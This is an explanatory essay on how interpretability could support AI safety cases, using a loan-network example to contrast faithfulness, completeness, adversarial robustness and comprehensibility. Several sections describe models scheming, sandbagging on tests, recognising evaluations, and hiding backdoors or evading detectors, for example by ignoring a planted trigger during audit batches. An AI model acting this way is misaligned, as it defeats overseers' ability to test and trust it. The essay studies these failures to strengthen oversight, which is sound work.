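# What Kind of Interpretability an AI Safety Case Needs

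## Safety cases and the ways of looking inside a model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Since 2024, AI companies, academics and government institutes have been trying to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the evidence in these cases so far comes from how models behave on tests, but different internal processes can produce the same good behaviour. Interpretability, which covers any method that uses a model's internal workings to explain what it represents or why it behaves as it does, could therefore be another source of evidence.

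### What goes into a safety case

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, under which the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given application in a given environment. Because the case must be comprehensible, a correct argument that its readers cannot follow fails the standard.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The case must explain why passing tests or following standards implies an acceptable level of risk, rather than just list the tests passed and standards followed. In their sketch of an AI safety case,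 risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an example that connects the claim "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score. They set no numerical threshold because, they argue, nobody can yet evaluate one reliably. They split the claim into one sub-claim about familiar kinds of cyberattack and another about novel kinds. For the familiar kinds they list risk models, each made of an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They choose the easiest scenarios because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They then replace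 the real-world ability with proxy tasks such as Capture-the-Flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. Evidence can directly settle the last claim, that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline.

Each step down in the safety case depends on a side-claim. The list of risk models must be complete, the exercises must resemble real attacks, and the test must have elicited what the model can really do.

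Reasons why an argument might fail are called defeaters, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sorts. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a tester seeing the model break into a copy of a power company's network. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. Evidence of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, would undercut the low score in the cyber example without proving that the model is dangerous. Under the method that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies, an unresolved defeater of either sort leaves its claim unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the top one. Much of what interpretability could contribute to a safety case is an answer to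 undercutting defeaters, since they tend to concern why a model got the test result it did.

### From nuclear plants to frontier models

Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their own systems. Safety cases made developers responsible for doing so, and the defence, aerospace and car industries adopted them. By August 2024, AISI could cite Anthropic's plans for more dangerous models, which included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's framework, which listed a safety case checked by a red team (people whose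 job is to break the system).

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out the four arguments usually used in AI safety cases. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

Specialists in safety engineering have doubts about applying safety cases to AI. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly argue at deployment that testers found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout design. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, attribute the difficulty to the technology. Engineers specify an aircraft part before they build it, but developers discover a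 large model's abilities after training and cannot trace its behaviour to components they understand. The paper lists "mechanistic" evidence, which comes from a model's internals, as one of seven families of evidence a case can draw on.

An outside review of a real safety case showed the limits of behavioural evidence. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It claimed that severe harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (a grasp of what the model is and what circumstances it is in), and that tests showed the model did not have both. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.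 Against the claim that severe harm requires stealth, they cited the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines with no stealth involved. To assess the claim about the model's abilities, they asked how much more likely the test results would be if it were true than if it were false. They found that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment. They also noted that nothing ruled out sandbagging. Their underlying complaint was that DeepMind had used tests of behaviour to support a claim about the absence of something inside the model.

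### Which part of the risk interpretability could lower

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, offer a way to see where internal evidence would help. They write the risk as a product:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it schemes)

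With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the product is 0.001, and halving any factor halves the product. They do not expect anyone to fill in trustworthy numbers today. The formula is useful because each type of argument can lower a particular factor. Showing that a model cannot reason its way to a scheme lowers the first. The third falls if the model is too weak to do serious damage, or if monitoring and other controls would stop it.

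Interpretability bears most directly on the middle factor. Developers can put a model in honeypots, staged situations where it appears to be able to misbehave, for example by copying its own weights to an outside server. Good behaviour in a honeypot is reassuring only if the model is not faking it because it suspects a test. A reliable reading of the model's internals could rule that out.

An indirect route may matter more. Capability tests supply the evidence that the first and third factors are low, so sandbagging would undermine both estimates at once, even though they look separate. Balesni and colleagues point out that a developer cannot argue that the model is unable to sandbag when the test measures the abilities that sandbagging needs. The remaining options are to train the model in ways that force it to perform at its best, or to monitor it for signs of holding back.

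In 2024 they judged that no safety case could rest mainly on arguments about the middle factor, and described interpretability arguments as nascent. Clymer and colleagues had similarly concluded that an interpretability argument could be strong in principle, because it covers all of a model's computation, but that it would have to show that no dangerous reasoning occurs anywhere in the model, and the tools may lack the resolution to detect such reasoning. Developers have since begun to use these tools on models they release. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in its audits before deployment.

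### Reading what a model writes

The easiest way to find out what a model is doing is to read its output. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought gives a monitor much more evidence than the answer alone. But Clymer and colleagues list three ways in which it can mislead. The model may be able to carry out a dangerous plan without writing it down, it may encode the plan in innocent-looking text, or the plan may be too complex for a reader to recognise as dangerous.

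Balesni and colleagues also sort scheming by who could see it. Visible scheming is stated plainly in the text, while obfuscated scheming is in the text but disguised. Hidden scheming takes place inside the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for a piece of text, and leaves no trace in the text itself. Reading the chain of thought can detect visible scheming, but detecting hidden scheming requires reading the activations.

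### Reading activations

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can start from a human concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or they can take the network apart and work out what each part does.

Probes, which belong to the first approach, are small classifiers that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is a lie. Balesni and colleagues suggest a simple recipe, which they present as speculative. Researchers run a model on descriptions of people or AIs scheming and record the average activation, then do the same with descriptions of honest conduct. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction in activation space. They then measure how closely the model's activation on a new text matches that direction, and raise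 an alarm if the match exceeds a set threshold. The recipe assumes that a direction learned from descriptions of other schemers will also show up when the model itself schemes. A model that is only discussing deception might also set off the alarm.

Sparse autoencoders do not require researchers to name the concept in advance. They address an awkward fact about neural networks, which is that a single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons reads as a jumble. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned stock:

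activation ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

Almost all the strengths are zero for any given text, and people can label many of the features. For a sentence about a tangerine, the sum might include one feature for the colour orange and another for fruit.

Circuit tracing is the study of how such parts work together. A circuit is a small piece of the network's wiring that accounts for one behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers who took the model apart found that it used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Its correct answers alone would not have revealed this. Language models are far harder to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that one readable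 feature typically draws on many neurons, each of which transforms its input in its own way, so an accurate diagram can be too large to use.

The newest methods translate activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back into an activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the text showed "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model had reached the end of the line. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that it recognised it was being tested, although its own writing never mentioned this. These explanations are easier to use than a list of features, but their fluency also makes errors easier to believe. One explanation cited a phrase about a white jacket that appeared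 nowhere in the original text. A reader can catch that error by checking the transcript, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

### Four claims and their logical form

Developers, regulators and the public want to use these methods to support four claims: that a model is not deceiving its overseers, that testers have fully measured its capabilities, that it has no backdoor, and that someone can explain it to the people entitled to an explanation. Each claim would need different evidence to establish it.

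A developer may cite a detector's silence as evidence that a model is not deceiving anyone. This is useful evidence only if the detector reliably flags deception when it occurs. Let *s* be the share of deceptive cases it flags and *f* the share of honest cases it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that a case is honest by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*). Suppose one case in ten is deceptive and *f* is 1%. If the detector catches half of the deceptive cases, a silent reading still leaves about a 5% chance of deception. If it catches 99% of them, the chance drops to about 0.1%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on *s*, which researchers can measure only with known examples of real deception. The measured rate must also hold for the model under examination, which may be better at avoiding detection than the models in the examples.

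Showing that a model lacks a capability takes far more evidence than showing that it has one. A single success, by any method of prompting or further training, proves that a model can write a working exploit. To show that it can't, a developer must establish that no method available to any potential user would succeed, so one missed method that works would overturn the claim. Testers can try only some methods, and people keep inventing new ones after release. Buhl and colleagues therefore include a margin in their example for a year's improvement in prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must write a new case. Evidence from inside the model could help modestly by revealing an ability that the tests missed, but proving that no such ability exists is much harder.

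A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Claiming that a model has no backdoor is a claim about every possible input, and there are too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten. After a million clean tests on random samples, we could be 95% confident that bad behaviour turns up in fewer than about three in a million inputs of the kind tested. That bound would be useful against what Clymer and colleagues call black swans, rare inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour by bad luck. It is almost no help against an attacker who already knows the trigger and can type it in at will. An argument that a model has no backdoor therefore needs some way to cover inputs that nobody has tried. A method that examines the model's internals only while it processes ordinary text can miss a backdoor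 for the same reason that tests can.

Explanations that people are entitled to are different again, because whether a statement qualifies depends on the person receiving it. A circuit diagram may be accurate and let an engineer predict the model's next mistake, yet give a rejected loan applicant no way to contest the decision. The same holds for the people who approve a model's release. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a complete safety case that its decision makers do not understand. They propose that decision makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests for each ability but have not yet tried them on anyone.

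## Four properties an explanation of a model can have

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that machine learning researchers wanted interpretable models for varied and sometimes conflicting reasons, and concluded that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should first give a specific definition. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, still found researchers using words such as "transparency" and "reliability" loosely or interchangeably. A safety case needs separate definitions of faithfulness, completeness, adversarial robustness and comprehensibility. An invented loan model shows how an explanation can have some of these properties and lack others.

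A lender uses a neural network to decide who gets a loan. The network approves everyone who earns more than 50,000. It also approves applicant number 7,310,442 at any income, because an employee planted that exception for an accomplice, who earns 30,000. Ten million people apply, and half of them earn more than 50,000. Inside the network, one group of units responds to incomes above 50,000 and another responds to the accomplice's number. The network approves an applicant if either group is active. The application form also asks for an occupation, which the network ignores.

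Someone asks how the network decides and receives four explanations:

- **The income rule:** "It approves people who earn more than 50,000."
- **The weight list:** a printout of the network's million weights, the numbers that fix how it responds to any input.
- **Ana's reason:** "It refused Ana because she earns 42,000. On 51,000 she would have got the loan."
- **The occupation story:** "It favours people in stable professional jobs, because they repay reliably." Somebody made this up because it sounds sensible.

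### Faithfulness

A faithful explanation identifies what caused the behaviour, so changing that cause changes the behaviour as predicted. An auditor can test Ana's reason by raising the income on her form to 51,000 and nothing else, then running the network again, and it approves her. The occupation explanation fails the same test, because changing the occupation from surgeon to cleaner at the same income never changes a decision.

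Auditors can also make the change inside the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the interchange intervention, which copies part of a network's activity from one run into another. To test the income rule this way, an auditor runs the network on Ben, who earns 80,000, and records the activity of the income units. The auditor then runs it on Ana with her income units overwritten by Ben's. If those units do what the income rule implies, the network should now approve her. Many such swaps give a score:

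interchange intervention accuracy = share of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same decision

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts a test of this kind on a language model. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". If the model was using that feature to reach its answer, then replacing it with a feature for another state should change the answer, a prediction that could have failed. When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

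An explanation that convinces people may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call how convincing an explanation is its plausibility, and warn against confusing this with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used. They also argue that people can't assess faithfulness by whether an explanation seems right, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation.

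Testing whether an explanation helps people do better work doesn't show whether it describes how the model decides, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights more, even though the highlighted words played no special part in any decision. The occupation story can help people in a similar way. Suppose that half the applicants are professionals, and that 90% of professionals and 10% of the other applicants earn more than 50,000. A loan officer who believes the story will correctly predict 90% of the decisions.

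A faithfulness score also depends on which inputs and interventions the testers tried. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes such scores as averages over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions, and points out that changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, the same explanation could score well on a mild test that swaps each internal variable with a probability of one in ten, but badly on a severe test that raises the probability to one half.

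Asiaee also gives the number of tests that will estimate such an average to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, when the testers fix that number in advance:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this comes to about 18,400 tests, which a lender could easily run. But the employee needed to hide only one applicant, and one percentage point of ten million applicants is 100,000 people.

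### Completeness

Ana's reason is faithful, but it leaves out how the network treats almost everyone else. Completeness is the share of the model's computation, over a stated set of inputs, that an explanation accounts for. When researchers can use an explanation to rebuild a model's activations, they commonly measure completeness by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

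h is the real activation, ĥ is the version rebuilt from the explanation, and h̄ is the average activation over the evaluation set. The double bars give the length of the difference between two activations, and E takes the average over inputs. The top of the fraction is the explanation's average squared error, and the bottom is the average squared error from guessing h̄ for every input. As Šekrst and Geld explain, a score of 1 means exact recovery and a score of 0 means the explanation does no better than guessing h̄.

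To apply the formula to the loan network, let h be its decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The average is about 0.5, so the constant guess has a squared error of 0.25. The income rule is wrong only about the accomplice, which gives it an average squared error of one in ten million:

FVE of the income rule = 1 − 0.0000001 / 0.25 = 0.9999996

The weight list scores exactly 1, since anyone who runs it reproduces every decision.

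The occupation explanation is wrong about one applicant in ten, so it scores 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6, even though occupation plays no part in the computation. The formula measures only how well an explanation reconstructs the numbers, so a fact that is merely correlated with the real cause can raise the score. A high score is therefore evidence of completeness only if the explanation has also passed an intervention test.

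Šekrst and Geld raise this objection to natural language autoencoders. Anthropic counts an autoencoder's explanation of an activation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of that activation. They argue that a sentence can hold enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports their objection. The true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations every time, but it beat fluent rivals containing false claims in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%.

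Two scores called "explained variance" may not be comparable, because researchers calculate them differently. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses a version that does not subtract the average activation in the denominator, as the standard formula does. For example, if a unit's value is 100 half the time and 101 the other half, always guessing 100.5 scores 0 under the standard formula and 0.99998 under this version.

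The standard formula can also overrate an explanation if activations vary far more in one direction than in all the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report sparse autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Researchers therefore often report a second figure, the fraction of loss recovered, which *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes as applying the same test to the language model's predictions. They delete an activation, measure how much worse the model predicts the next word, and then measure how much of that decline the rebuilt activation reverses.

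All of these are averages over sampled inputs. A guarantee has a different form:

for every input x, |network(x) − explanation(x)| ≤ ε

The income rule has a nearly perfect average score but fails this condition completely, because it is as wrong as possible about the accomplice. An auditor who checks a random million of the ten million applications has a 90% chance of missing the accomplice, and would then record a score of exactly 1.

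A guarantee over all inputs usually requires reasoning from the weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows how to do this for small networks. Researchers use their explanation of a network to write a program that computes a proved lower bound on the network's accuracy. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length, so the tightness of the bound is also a test of the explanation.

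Such a proof removes the sampling error, but accuracy is itself an average. A proof that the loan network follows the income rule for at least 99.9999% of applicants would be valid but would still allow ten exceptions. An attempt to prove that the network never approves anyone earning 50,000 or less would fail, and an auditor who investigated the failure might find the secret number.

### The same words in research on circuits

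Researchers who study circuits use "faithfulness" and "completeness" in their own sense, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out who is receiving something. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to a shop and then breaks off just as John is handing a drink to someone, the model should supply "Mary". They traced most of the work to 26 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. To see how well a circuit works alone, they knock out everything else by replacing its activity with an average. Let F be the average margin by which the right name beats the wrong one, M the whole model and C the circuit. They then ask for:

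faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit

They explain why the second condition is needed with a toy model that has two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. One circuit alone performs as well as the whole model, so it counts as faithful. But if researchers knock it out, the model still does the task using the other, so an explanation that includes only the first circuit is incomplete.

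The loan network has a similar either-or design. If we knock out the income units, the income rule predicts no approvals, but the network still approves the accomplice. Because F is an average, the gap is only one applicant in ten million, and a tester would notice it only if the sample included the accomplice's application.

In a circuits paper, "faithfulness" measures how much of a behaviour the circuit reproduces, which is closer to the completeness that a safety case needs. "Completeness" in the same paper is a kind of intervention test. A faithfulness score from this literature does not prove that an explanation found the real causes.

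Wang and colleagues could not try every subset, because each extra component doubles the number of subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. When they built subsets step by step to make the gap as large as possible, they found a gap equal to 87% of the model's original margin. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same criteria and also checks whether the circuit works on prompts not used to choose it.

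### Adversarial robustness

The hardest of those tests came from researchers looking for failures in their own explanation. A safety case may also need adversarial robustness, meaning that the interpretability method still gives the right answer when the model, its training or a third party works against it.

The phrase more often describes a model that resists misleading inputs. Lipton mentions people who raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more able to repay. They fool the model, but an explanation of how the model computes scores would still be correct. An adversary of an interpretability method instead fools the people examining the model.

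The model itself can be that adversary. The loan network is too simple, but if the lender replaced it with a language model that reads whole application files, the new model might detect that a batch came from the auditors and ignore the secret number until the batch ended. Every explanation drawn from those runs would then support the income rule. Natural language autoencoders may have an additional weakness here, because the part that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under examination and might share any tendency that model has to conceal something.

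Training can defeat a method without anyone intending it. Suppose the auditors build a detector for units that respond to a single applicant number, and the lender penalises the network in training whenever the detector fires. Training can lower the penalty by removing the exception or by spreading it across thousands of units, none of which sets off the detector, so the auditors can no longer tell from a silent detector whether the exception is gone. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about natural language autoencoders, raises the same worry about rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions of their activations. Lipton warned in 2016 that developers might, deliberately or not, optimise an algorithm to give misleading but plausible explanations.

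The third adversary is a person who tampered with the model, such as the employee who planted the exception. The employee knows the secret number and may know how the auditors work, and so can hide the exception where they are least likely to look. The employee might also change the model's explanations without changing its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work on training models to copy another model's decisions while producing different explanations. More crudely, the employee could give the auditors the weights of a clean network.

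To test robustness, auditors have to specify the adversary, including what it can see and change. A red team then plays the adversary and tries to make the method give a wrong answer, and the auditors report the error rate under attack. The result applies only to attackers with the same access as the red team and no more skill. For example, a method that catches every exception a human red team plants could still fail after training has penalised the model for being caught.

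Two of the loan explanations remain accurate despite the exception the employee planted. The weight list does if the auditors copy it from the system that makes the decisions. Ana's reason does too, because it comes from rerunning her application with a different income, which the exception doesn't affect. The accomplice's application would still be approved if rerun with a lower income, which would show that the approval had some other cause. Someone could infer the income rule from a million ordinary decisions, but it misses the exception.

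### Comprehensibility

An explanation is comprehensible if a named kind of person can use it to predict, question or contest what the model does. Lipton distinguishes several senses in which people might call a model transparent. In the strictest sense, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step in a reasonable time. In another, decomposability, each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. Simple kinds of model are not automatically transparent. Lipton points out that an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

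The weight list fails on both counts. Rudner and Toner object to calling neural networks "black boxes" because anyone with access can look at the parameters. The problem, they say, is that nobody can easily connect millions of numbers to the concepts people care about.

Different people also need different things from an explanation. In *Interpretability requirements*, a guide from a programme on assuring autonomous systems, Ward distinguishes developers, who mostly need the model's overall logic, from end users, who need to understand individual decisions. Ward adds that accident investigators also need to know why the system made a particular decision. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish asking why a model made one decision from asking how it solves a whole class of problems. Ana's reason helps her but is of little use to a developer. The income rule lets a manager forecast next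 year's lending. A fraud investigator needs the secret number, which appears only in the weight list, where the investigator can't find it.

To test comprehensibility, researchers have to choose the people and the task. In one approach, which Jacovi and Goldberg call forward simulation, researchers give people an input and an explanation and ask them to predict the model's decision. A comparison group without the explanation would show how much it helped.

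Lipton suggests that an explanation used to contest a decision must make claims that someone could show to be false, and must offer a way to change the decision if they are. Ana's reason meets both conditions. If her payslips show 52,000, the lender had the wrong figure and should run the application again.

A loan officer can use the occupation story to predict nine decisions in ten. But if Ana relies on it and finds a permanent professional job at the same salary, the network will reject her application again. An explanation can therefore be comprehensible for one purpose and useless for another, while being unfaithful to the network in both cases.

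Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as standard training of natural language autoencoders continued, their explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details.

### How the four explanations compare

| Explanation | Faithful | Complete | Robust against the employee | Comprehensible |
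|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule | For everyone but the accomplice | 0.9999996 on average, with no guarantee | No | To almost anyone |
| Weight list | Yes | For every input | Yes, if copied from the live system | To nobody |
| Ana's reason | For Ana | No | Yes, for her decision | To Ana |
| Occupation story | No | Scores 0.6 through correlation alone | No | To a loan officer making predictions |

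Of the four properties, the weight list lacks only comprehensibility, and Ana's reason lacks only completeness. For ordinary applicants the income rule is faithful, nearly complete and easy to read, but the employee can evade it. The loan officer can understand the occupation story, but it isn't faithful.

Two additions to the example separate the remaining pairs. Suppose the form also records each applicant's tax band, which the network ignores, and that a new band starts just above 50,000. An explanation in terms of tax bands would explain as much variance as the income rule, but it would be as unfaithful as the occupation story. Now suppose the network has a unit that becomes active whenever the secret number is entered but feeds into nothing else. If nobody can alter the network afterwards, an alarm attached to this unit would catch every use of the number, however the accomplice fills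 in the rest of the form. Switching the unit off would change no decision, though, so a reading of it is robust against the accomplice without being faithful. Probes can be like this alarm because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, they detect correlations in a model's activations rather than causes.

### True on average, false where it matters

Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and a critic who looks hard enough can always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose grading faithfulness, either by model and task or by region of the input space, rather than judging it as all or nothing. On this view, the income rule is faithful for 9,999,999 applicants and unfaithful for one. The manager who forecasts lending can ignore that exception, but the fraud investigator cares only about it.

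The same choice arises in the mathematics. Geiger and colleagues measure how far an explanation departs from a model with a chosen statistic, such as the average disagreement over a range of interventions. They also mention earlier work that uses the largest disagreement instead. The income rule's average disagreement over all applicants is one in ten million, but its largest is 1, the worst possible. The average is the right measure for a claim about typical behaviour, but a claim that something never happens requires the maximum, and for that claim the income rule is unfaithful however high its average score. Searching for failures helps to find the maximum, but reporting the results as an average can hide it again. Asiaee describes how testers can concentrate on suspected failures and then reweight the results to recover the original average, which would again give the accomplice a weight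 of one in ten million.

The problem is harder to spot when the outcome looks good. Suppose the accomplice gets a loan on an income of 30,000 and repays it on time. A lender who judges the network by repayments would count this as a success. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls this a mechanistic anomaly, a case where the model does well on an input for a different reason from the usual one. The paper proposes to detect anomalies by collecting the reasons that explain a model's good performance on ordinary inputs, then checking whether those reasons alone would predict good performance on the new input. They would not predict it for the accomplice, because the usual reason is a high income. According to the paper, the approaches of the time could not solve this problem.

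### Explanations that only a machine can check

Suppose a second AI system reads the weight list and reports that the network approves nobody on 50,000 or less except applicant 7,310,442. The analysis behind this report is correct and complete, but no person can follow it.

Researchers disagree about whether an analysis like this would count as interpretability. Geiger and colleagues describe the field as one that provides intelligible algorithms, which would exclude this analysis. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, and they do not require that the knowledge be simple enough for a person to grasp. The wider definition suits safety cases better. The second system used the network's internals to find out why the network behaves as it does, and its report would expose the fraud.

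*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* argues for developing explanations of this kind. Looking for understandable representations works only as far as people can grasp a network's concepts. Formal proofs avoid that limit, but strong proofs about large networks seem out of reach. The paper's alternative is the heuristic argument, a formal object like a proof, and a person could check each step without understanding the whole. It does not have to make its conclusion certain, so it can be much shorter than a proof. Its weak point is robustness, because an adversary could choose an argument that adds up all the positive terms in a sum and leaves out the negative ones. Researchers do not yet have a satisfactory way to deal with that.

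How much a safety case can rely on such an explanation depends on what checks it. A proof checker can be a short program that engineers inspect line by line. If it accepts a proof that the network approves nobody earning 50,000 or less, they can rely on the conclusion without reading the proof. They get much less assurance from a second AI system that reads the weights and reports no problems, because its report is another explanation that could be unfaithful or incomplete, and an adversary might have tampered with the second system too.

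Developers of natural language autoencoders already have to guard against explanations that only a machine can use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable. The two models could in principle develop a code that would represent the activation perfectly but mean nothing to people. To prevent this, Anthropic starts training from ordinary written summaries and penalises the describing model for departing from their style.

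A safety case must be comprehensible as a whole to the people who approve the model, even if a trustworthy checker verifies its proofs. They can leave a million-step proof to a machine, but they need to understand what the proof establishes, which inputs it covers and why they should trust the checker.

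## How faithful and how complete today's explanations are

Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and natural language autoencoders are the main methods for explaining a language model without first choosing a property to look for. Developers grade them mostly on reconstruction, which is how much of an activation can be rebuilt from the explanation, and the best versions recover between 60% and 85% of the variance. They do much worse when researchers check whether the explanations name real parts of the model or real causes of its behaviour.

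### What sparse autoencoders recover

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't directly check whether a sparse autoencoder has learned the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got around this by making artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four leading sparse autoencoder designs on these activations, setting each to the correct total number of features and the correct number to use at once.

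In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones, because a rare feature contributes little to the average error. This bias is a problem for safety work, where the feature that matters may rarely be active.

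Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary sparse autoencoders, trained on real language models, with deliberately restricted versions. In one, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction. The restricted versions should have scored far worse if the usual tests measured whether training had found meaningful features. Instead, they scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the ordinary ones on how easily a language model could label the features, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model through the features, and 0.79 against 0.85 on reconstruction. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the features are the model's own. The comparison doesn't prove that ordinary sparse autoencoders learn nothing, since a direction in the restricted version could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning.

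### Harmful requests as a practical test

A tool can be useful without finding the true features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders could outperform simpler methods at the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to rely less on coincidental patterns in its training data and so handle new disguises better.

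Researchers trained detectors of harmful requests on the activations of a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters. They then tested the detectors on new datasets, new jailbreaks, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A linear probe trained on the whole activation was nearly perfect even on the new material. A detector that used a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new material. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the probe.

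One of their checks, which bears directly on completeness, was to train a linear probe on the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This probe also did significantly worse on new material than a probe trained on the original activations. The sparse autoencoder had apparently discarded some of the information about harmful intent, so an auditor who looked only at its features could miss something that the model represents and that a linear probe can find.

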